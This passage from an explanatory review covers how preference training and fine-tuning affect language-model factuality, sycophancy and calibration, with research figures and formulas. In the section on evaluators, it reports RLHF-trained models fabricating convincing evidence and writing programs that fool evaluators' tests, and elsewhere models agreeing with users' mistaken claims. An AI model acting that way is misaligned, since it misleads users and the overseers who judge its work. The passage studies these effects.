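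Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In Anthropic's comparisons, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's stated views. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that the researchers explicitly told the model to deceive people when it wrote the answers for the human study. That study shows that such answers can win approval, but not that ordinary training produces them.

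In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju at Harvard asked four small models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes. The models agreed with less than 40% of the statements before post-training and more than 80% after SFT and either PPO or DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. The researchers suggest that the models learned from the data to go along with users' claims.

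A simpler explanation, that the models became more likely to say "yes", would also fit their results. Their ethics test described 983 immoral actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. The rate of wrong "no" answers fell from 57% to about 40%. A model that said "yes" more often would look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. It would also confirm more of its users' misconceptions.

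### When preference training lowers TruthfulQA scores

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also ran TruthfulQA, and their result seems to contradict InstructGPT's. They tested three open Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons, then applied PPO to one copy and DPO to another. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 25% on average, mostly because of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The 25% is apparently a relative change, like a drop from 40% to 30%, since the paper also reports a 150% rise in a bias score that cannot exceed 1.

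The data probably account for much of the difference. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers and considered truthfulness when they ranked outputs. In Anthropic's dataset, a language model wrote the answers, and people chose the more helpful or harmless one from each pair. In one pair, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the US, and neither answer names a candy. SFT on the preferred answer in such pairs trains a model to reply conversationally without answering the question.

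Ouyang and colleagues also used a different test. They scored written answers and included a few examples in the prompt, whereas Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju gave no examples and had the models choose from four or five options. Conversational training may make that task harder for a small model. But GPT-4's large gain after RLHF was also on multiple-choice questions, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

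Small models also know less, which leaves preference training with fewer correct answers to bring out. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. For truthfulness, GPT-4's gain counts against this prediction. But size alone does not determine the result, since even the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 52% of the time when OpenAI left out the extra pre-training text. The Harvard result is best read as a warning about general-purpose preference data, because raters who choose the friendlier or safer answer do not necessarily choose the truer one.

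### Errors that evaluators stop noticing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors more persuasive, and so harder for the people who supply the feedback to spot. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and to argue for each answer, then trained it further with PPO. One version used a reward model fitted to human judgements on this task. Another used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

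A second experiment used programming problems and an open coding model. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. The table shows how it changed the evaluators' judgements. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

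| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so lack of effort doesn't explain their poor performance.

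Before RLHF, the model already invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments for wrong answers were also often inconsistent. In one, the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

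The researchers also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers instead of an imitation of human judgement. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators were easier to persuade because they had only three minutes to check each answer. Each passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), too long to read carefully in that time, so they had to rely on the model's argument. More time might well shrink the effect, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that developers often collect feedback from anonymous users who spend even less time on each answer. The errors also concerned supplied passages and programs rather than facts about the world, which are even harder to check without a source at hand.

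### Near-certain errors in five pairs of models

A model's token probabilities can mislead in much the same way. Software can use them to decide which answers a person should check, but this works only if wrong answers tend to have low probabilities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how post-training affects this by comparing five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their "instruct" versions, which developers release after post-training. The 22,267 questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works.

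They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

They counted an error as highly confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence, though the capital is Regina. The measure averages over tokens, so it can exceed the probability of the full answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 give $\bar p = 0.96$, but the model would produce all three only 88% of the time.

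The table shows each base model's result followed by its instruct version's. The fourth column gives the share of highly confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Wrong, of confident answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
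| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase arises because the instruct models were highly confident more often in general. They also gave roughly two to four times as many confident correct answers. The fourth column allows for this and still shows a serious problem. A model that is at least 95% confident should be wrong no more than about 5% of the time. The base models met that standard, but the instruct models were wrong 11–26% of the time.

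The instruct models' lower accuracy is odd and may partly reflect the scoring, which searched each answer for a known name of the correct entity. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so those at least are mostly real. However, in the same paper's breakdown by dataset, the instruct models are more accurate. Mistral-7B's accuracy there rises after post-training from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B's confident errors also grow tenfold in the breakdown instead of 35-fold. Post-training clearly increased confident errors in both sets of figures, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

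Chatbot users also don't see these probabilities. A model can give "Saskatoon" a probability of 99% and still write "I think it's Saskatoon". The results matter most for software that filters answers by token probability, and they cover only fairly small models.

### The chat template and the stages of training

Instruct models normally receive questions inside a chat template, formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Huang and colleagues removed the template to test whether it caused the overconfidence.

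| Model | Base | Instruct, with template | Instruct, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this. Removing the template left about half of the additional errors for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the bare prompt left out. The safest reading is that both the weights and the template matter.

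Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, has a published checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Comparing these checkpoints shows which stages contributed. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so differences in length hardly affect the confidence measure.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
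| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Every stage made the model more confident. DPO added 363 confident errors, more than SFT (195) or RLVR (231). Standard RLVR does not reward a model for expressing doubt, but a later section covers reward schemes that do.

The apparent effect is larger in Zephyr, a series of checkpoints based on Mistral-7B. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13 and the DPO model 655. These counts are hard to compare because the SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, the DPO model's answers were three times as long, and the average probability of a full sentence depends largely on filler words. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

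None of five filtering methods applied while the model answers removed more than 8.3% of confident errors when set to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. When the researchers resampled, 68% of the confident errors came back. This is roughly as expected, because an answer whose tokens all have high probability will usually recur. Telling Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" unless it was completely confident eliminated 75% of its confident errors, but also about 35% of its correct answers.

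Simple classifiers that read a late layer of Mistral-7B could still separate confident correct answers from confident errors, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was almost the same before training and after ten epochs of DPO. DPO apparently preserved the internal evidence of error while making the output probabilities a worse guide to errors.

### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

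Part of the explanation lies in the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each preference pair changes the model. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which was 38% in the earlier example with a scaled margin $\beta\Delta$ of 0.5. This weight falls to about 5% at a scaled margin of 3 and 0.25% at 6. Because it never reaches zero, every further epoch widens the gap, though more and more slowly.

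Conflicting verdicts on the same pair would stop this growth. If 70% of judges preferred one answer and 30% the other, their opposing effects would balance at a margin of about 0.85, the same gap a reward model would learn. But preference datasets typically record only one verdict per pair, and the loss treats it as unanimous.

Huang and colleagues prove that the margin has no upper limit even when the pair concerns a fact that the reference model never learned. A model can therefore reduce the loss by becoming more certain without learning anything more. The proof covers only pairs in the training data, but experiments showed that the overconfidence also spreads to test questions that had almost no overlap with those pairs. During ten epochs of DPO on 3,000 general preference pairs, the average lead of Mistral-7B's top choice for the first token on the test questions grew from 3.6 to 4.5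 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities).

The push against rejected answers can also sharpen a model's existing favourites. At each point in a rejected answer, training lowers the logit of the rejected token and raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have:

$$\text{change in logit of } v \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{rejected token}]$$

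Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the last is rejected. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%. The most likely continuation becomes more likely, while the middle one becomes less likely even though no judge rejected it.

In a real model, updating on one answer also affects many related answers, so this side effect can reach answers that the judge preferred. Ren and Sutherland found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) that long DPO training can make even the preferred answers less likely. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers.

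### Putting a ceiling on the margin

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding a wider gap once it is wide enough:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad M = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Once the scaled margin passes $M$, the pair no longer influences training. $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, $M$ is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls towards 1.4 as the model becomes less certain.

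Adjusting the ceiling probably matters less than having one. The starting model's average entropy on the test questions was about 0.9 out of a possible 10.4, which would put the ceiling near 3.5. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling 142 and the best adjustable one 138.

The table follows Mistral-7B over ten epochs on the full set of questions.

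| Epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight epochs, compared with 2.4% after one. The ceiling therefore mainly protects against overtraining, which a developer could also avoid by stopping earlier. A stronger KL penalty works too. With $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.2, one epoch of ordinary DPO produced 1,595 confident errors, almost the same as the 1,593 with the ceiling.

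The ceiling also does not undo the damage from earlier post-training. This experiment started from Mistral's instruct model, which the paper calls a base checkpoint and which already made 1,615 confident errors. Training with the ceiling for ten epochs reduced that number by only 135, and the ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. Results on other models varied. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 made 132 confident errors after two epochs of ordinary DPO and 94 after two epochs with the ceiling. On Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO caused no runaway growth in the margin, the ceiling made little difference.

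F-DPO, the factuality method that Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, has the opposite effect. Its added constant keeps a preference pair at nearly full influence until the scaled margin approaches 10, far above the ceiling of 3.8. Its lower hallucination rates could therefore come with greater confidence in the remaining errors, so its calibration on obscure facts is worth testing before anyone relies on its probabilities.

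## Why errors first fall and then rise when a model is fine-tuned on new facts

Preference training normally starts from an SFT model, so any effect SFT had on the model's use of facts carries over. The FLAME results suggested that unfamiliar facts in the example answers make a model less accurate, as researchers had suspected for some years. In 2024, a team from the Technion and Google measured the effect and found that the model improves at first and becomes less accurate only late in training.

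### The conjecture

An early version of the suspicion appears in Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate what people did. Someone who writes an example answer often knows things the model doesn't, so to imitate that person, the model has to guess the missing information and write as confidently as if it had looked it up.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to facts in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as containing a kind of graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. An example that gives the genre of Star Wars as sci-fi teaches the model to output a stored fact if the graph contains it, but one that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to produce a title even if *Solo* isn't in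 the graph. People who write the examples can't see the graph, so they can't tell whether the model already has the facts they are using. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because the larger model has more facts to draw on.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) argued that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may either memorise that answer, which he considered harmless but not very useful, or generalise from the example and learn to make things up. He concluded that supervised training alone cannot make a model truthful, and that reinforcement learning is needed to penalise made-up answers.

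One reader of Goldberg's post objected that the SFT version of InstructGPT made things up less often than the RLHF version. But that result came from tasks with supplied documents, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory. Another reader made the stronger objection that fine-tuning, if it changes all of a model's weights, might add the missing fact to the graph, as pre-training does, in which case it would not teach the model to invent facts.

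### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning all the weights of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They took 12 kinds of question, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels, from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" built from the public database Wikidata. They dropped questions with several right answers. No name in the training questions or answers appeared in the test, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

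The researchers also needed to know which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question using 10 different prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the 170 answers to each question to place the fact in one of four grades.

| Grade | Rule | Example | Share of test |
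|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 26% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 18% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 33% |

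Facts in the top three grades count as Known. A model might store a fact and still fail to produce it in 170 attempts, so some facts could be wrongly labelled Unknown. There can't be many, though, because none of the fine-tuned models that Gekhman and colleagues compared by grade got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues avoided inventing facts, although that would have been an easier way to get material the model had never seen. They point out that a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would contradict something the model already knows. It would therefore test how a model handles a correction, which may differ from how it handles a new fact.

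### Fifty passes through the data

Each fine-tuning set contained 6,142 examples, and the share that were Unknown ranged from 0% to 100% across sets. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

The model learned the Known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Its error rate on separate development questions was lowest after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and rose as it learned the rest. With a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, the test error rate was 57.0% at that point and 61.2% after 50 epochs. These rates are high partly because a third of the test questions are Unknown, so a model that made perfect use of its Known facts would still get about 33% wrong.

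When the researchers trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy fell much more steeply, from 37.5% to 25.8%. Most of the loss came from facts the base model had known best. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown questions. These two drops lowered overall accuracy by about 13.6 points, while small gains on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions added back about 1.9.

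A set with more Unknown examples also has fewer Known ones, and that alone could lower accuracy. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set, without replacing them, and trained again. This made almost no difference to peak accuracy but a large difference after 50 epochs. By then, the models trained only on the remaining Known examples had lost very little accuracy, while those trained on the full sets had declined in proportion to the share of Unknown examples.

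Errors fall at first because the model learns the task and gets better at producing facts it already stores. During that period the new facts are roughly neutral, though they take up places in the training set where Known facts would have been more useful. Errors rise later, as the model memorises the new facts. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that fine-tuning on new information first lowers hallucination and later raises it, is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the new facts cause the early improvement.

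The damage grew with the number of unfamiliar answers the model had memorised, which contradicts Goldberg's view that memorising one was harmless. Changing all the weights let the model learn the missing facts, as the reader who disagreed with him expected, but it also made the model lose others.

The model also got worse at unrelated kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues had kept seven relations out of the training data, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. Memorising Unknown facts about where places are, for instance, can make the model worse at naming founders. The drop on these seven relations was smaller, at most about 6 points compared with 14 on the kinds of question it was trained on. Higher and lower learning rates gave similar results.

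### What the memorised facts cost

To put numbers on this, Gekhman and colleagues recorded after every epoch how many training examples of each type the model had fitted, meaning that it now answered them correctly. They then estimated a linear regression across all their mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is in per cent, $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set. Fitting a Known example raises accuracy about as much as fitting an Unknown one lowers it.

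Take the half-and-half set and suppose that, early on, the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. (These shares are illustrative.) As fractions of the whole set they are 0.45 and 0.05, so

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

Once the model has fitted everything, both fractions are 0.5:

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

Between these two points, fitting the last of the Known examples raises accuracy by about 0.4 points, while fitting the Unknown ones lowers it by about 3.7. The formula therefore reproduces the shape of the curve, with accuracy rising while most newly fitted examples are Known and falling once most are Unknown.

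The regression is better for comparing the two effects than for predicting accuracy levels. Measured accuracy with the half-and-half training set was 43.0% and 38.8%, but the regression cannot predict more than 40.6% for such a set, whatever the values of the two fractions. It accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of its data points are successive epochs of the same training run, which tend to resemble one another. For the seven unfamiliar relations, the coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0, again about equal in size.

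### Why half-known facts make the best examples

The most familiar facts are not the best training material, even if unfamiliar facts are bad. The table shows test accuracy at the peak and after 50 epochs for training sets of equal size. The natural mix contains the four grades in the same proportions as EntityQuestions.

| Training facts | All questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
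|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts beats training on HighlyKnown ones by about three points, and most of that advantage comes from MaybeKnown test questions. The model does almost equally well on HighlyKnown questions either way.

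The SFT loss plausibly explains this. For an answer that is a single token with probability $p$, each training step pushes up the answer's logit (its raw score) in proportion to $1-p$. If the model already gives the right answer, Ernest Holmes, a probability of 95%, the push is only 0.05 and the example teaches it little. If it gives Punta Gorda, the capital of Toledo District, 45% and the wrong answer, Belmopan, 50%, the push is 0.55, and Punta Gorda needs to gain only about 0.1 logits on Belmopan to become the more likely answer. The model learns to favour the answer better supported by what it has stored, which may also help with other questions. If it gives Hubbard County, the right location for Benedict, 0.1% and Louisiana 30%, the push is close to 1, but Hubbard County has to gain 5.7 logits on Louisiana. That takes many more steps, and nothing the model has stored about Benedict favours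 the right answer, so learning it is unlikely to help with other questions.

These results also count against the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that fine-tuning teaches a model only style and format. The hypothesis is based on a model that became a competitive assistant after training on only 1,000 good examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, every training set used the same question format, yet the choice of facts changed how much of its stored knowledge the model could use.

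In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two newer models on MaybeKnown facts, which raised accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for Llama 3 8B. They also graded the facts again after training. For Qwen2, 3,618 facts left out of the training data had moved from WeaklyKnown or Unknown to HighlyKnown. No fact moved that far when they graded a model twice without training it in between, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Li, Fu and colleagues think the model worked out some of these answers from related facts. Better recall of stored facts would produce the same result, and it probably accounts for most of the 3,618, since 3,091 of them had been WeaklyKnown.

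Even with this training, about 9% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts dropped into the bottom two grades, compared with 1% for Llama 3. Accuracy peaked at 33.0% after eight epochs and fell to 30.5% by the twenty-fifth, although none of the training facts were Unknown. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent decline was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Unknown facts seem to be the main cause of the later rise in errors, but overtraining on other facts can contribute.

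### The same curve in Qwen and Llama

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of question and simplified the training data to 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The main test used other HighlyKnown facts, so every wrong answer is a case of factual forgetting, where the model fails on a question it reliably answered before.

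The smallest model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them, a gap of 11–12 points, so larger size reduced the loss only slightly, if at all.

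Comparing runs with and without the new facts gives the strongest evidence that those facts cause the decline, since both runs use the same model, format and Known examples. The early rise is less informative because the base model, by definition, already gets HighlyKnown facts right when its prompt includes worked examples, which left fine-tuning little room to improve on that.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the models recalled less reliably. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64% to 43%, but only to about 60% when training left out the new facts. The larger models lost 18–19 points on these questions. Similarly, with the natural mix in the 2024 experiment, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on MaybeKnown questions and 2.5 on HighlyKnown ones.

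The results differed for WeaklyKnown facts. The small model answered about 15–17% of them correctly before fine-tuning and about 14% after training on the full mixture, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make hard ones more difficult to retrieve, which would be another reason to include facts of moderate certainty.

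### Stopping early or leaving the new facts out

Developers can stop training early without knowing which facts are new. In the 2024 experiment, the model trained on the natural mix peaked at 43.5%, compared with 43.6% for the one trained only on MaybeKnown facts, so a developer who stops at the right moment gains almost nothing from sorting the facts first.

The best time to stop training varies, however. Performance peaked after 5–10 epochs for PaLM 2-S and after one or two for the small Qwen model in the replication. The two also differ when training is measured in weight updates. PaLM 2-S peaked after roughly 240 to 480 updates (about 48 per epoch), while Qwen, trained at a learning rate five times as high, peaked after 1,000 to 2,000 (about 1,000 per epoch). A developer therefore has to test the model on held-out questions during training. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that early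 stopping may work less well when the data cover many tasks, because performance on each task may peak at a different time.

Filtering out the Unknown examples before training makes it much less important when training stops, but it takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to grade their dataset, and the grades apply only to the model that produced the answers. They report that Meta used a version of the idea for Llama 3, choosing fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training. Filtering also discards questions that could teach a model to admit ignorance if their answers were changed to "I don't know". The next section covers this relabeling and other remedies, including the method in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which adds a few known facts late in training instead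 of filtering the whole dataset.

### Short answers and strict scoring

Most of this evidence comes from questions with answers a few words long. A biography mixes known and unknown facts, so a developer can't simply keep or discard the whole example according to its grade. Some results suggest that the effect extends beyond short answers. FLAME's results with biographies fit the pattern, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports reproducing it with open-domain instruction data. But short-answer experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect and the timing of the peak in ordinary post-training, which uses far more varied data.

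Gekhman and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. Of 100 non-matching answers they checked from the base model, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the reference answer. Exact-match scoring could slightly exaggerate the early improvement, because fine-tuning may teach a model to phrase its answers as the dataset does. It is much less likely to explain a 40-point fall on HighlyKnown questions.

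The experiments also measured something different from what Schulman predicted. He was concerned with a model that guesses when it doesn't know. PaLM 2-S answered every test question both at the peak and after 50 epochs, and it got nearly all of the Unknown ones wrong both times, so its accuracy could hardly show whether it had become more willing to guess. The decline came from questions whose answers it had known. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations whether the model has lost the fact or merely stopped producing it. They cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that is more direct evidence for Schulman's conjecture. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its reply resembles the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

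## What causes the later rise and how to prevent it

The fine-tuning experiments showed that a model loses old facts as it memorises new ones, but not why. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern of damage.

Schulman's explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact. The harm should then depend on how many unfamiliar questions the training data contain, not on what they are about. Another explanation is that a model has limited capacity for facts, so new ones push out old ones when space runs short. Losses should then affect all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new ones. The last explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so storing a new fact also alters old facts about similar things. Training on facts about an unfamiliar Manchester band would then damage the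 model's stored facts about Oasis more than those about goldfish.

### Signs of a learned habit

*Unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its training data gave to such questions. This suggests that the model learns a default response. It should produce a confident name if those training answers were confident names, and "I don't know" if they were "I don't know". Developers may therefore be able to choose what a model does when it lacks a fact.

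Models can also become overconfident without fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. They tested them on 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. A model that has no information about a person can do no better than assign each possible answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. With ten equally common universities, it would assign 10% to each, for an expected cross-entropy loss of 2.30. A model that puts 91% on one university and 1% on each of the others has an expected loss of 4.15.

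The models' loss on unfamiliar people rose above this baseline at about the time they began to learn facts about familiar ones. They were still less confident about unfamiliar people, so their confidence remained somewhat informative. The rise in loss shows that SFT isn't necessary for overconfident guessing, but it doesn't count against the habit explanation, because every training biography included all six details and the models never saw one left out.

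An experiment in *Stick to What You Know* comes closer to isolating the habit in ordinary training data. Researchers at AppTek and RWTH Aachen University sorted the factual claims in human-written answers by whether the Qwen3 4B base model could recall them. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied which claims the answers contained.

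| Claims in the training answers | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| All recallable | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half recallable | 13 | 39.5% |
| None recallable | 4 | 39.1% |

Each training set had the same number of refusals, but the model rarely declined unless the other answers in the set contained only claims it could recall. A plausible reason is that only that set follows a rule the model can learn, which is to answer when it has the facts and decline when it doesn't. This is good evidence for a habit, though it comes from one model, and the answers without recallable claims were also shorter.

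### A million invented places

To test the explanations for lost facts, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented facts about which country a place is in. In some runs, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. In others, they had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The runs used from 1,000 to a million facts, and the model learned all of them in every run.

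With a million facts about name-like places, accuracy on real facts that the model had reliably known fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than about 4 points, even with a million facts. The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with random ones. With 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for fully name-like places, 7.2 with one random piece, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The kind of answer hardly mattered, since invented countries and random codes did about as much damage as real countries.

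Limited capacity can't easily explain this, because a million facts about identifiers should need about as much room as a million about name-like places. A general habit of answering can't easily explain it either, because both kinds of training rewarded the model for answering questions about unfamiliar places, but only one did serious damage.

Interference predicts the difference. Kaplan and colleagues model a fact as a link between a vector $k$ that represents the place and a vector $u_y$ that represents each possible answer $y$. When the model learns that a new place is in country $a$, the score of country $y$ for an old place changes by approximately

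$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

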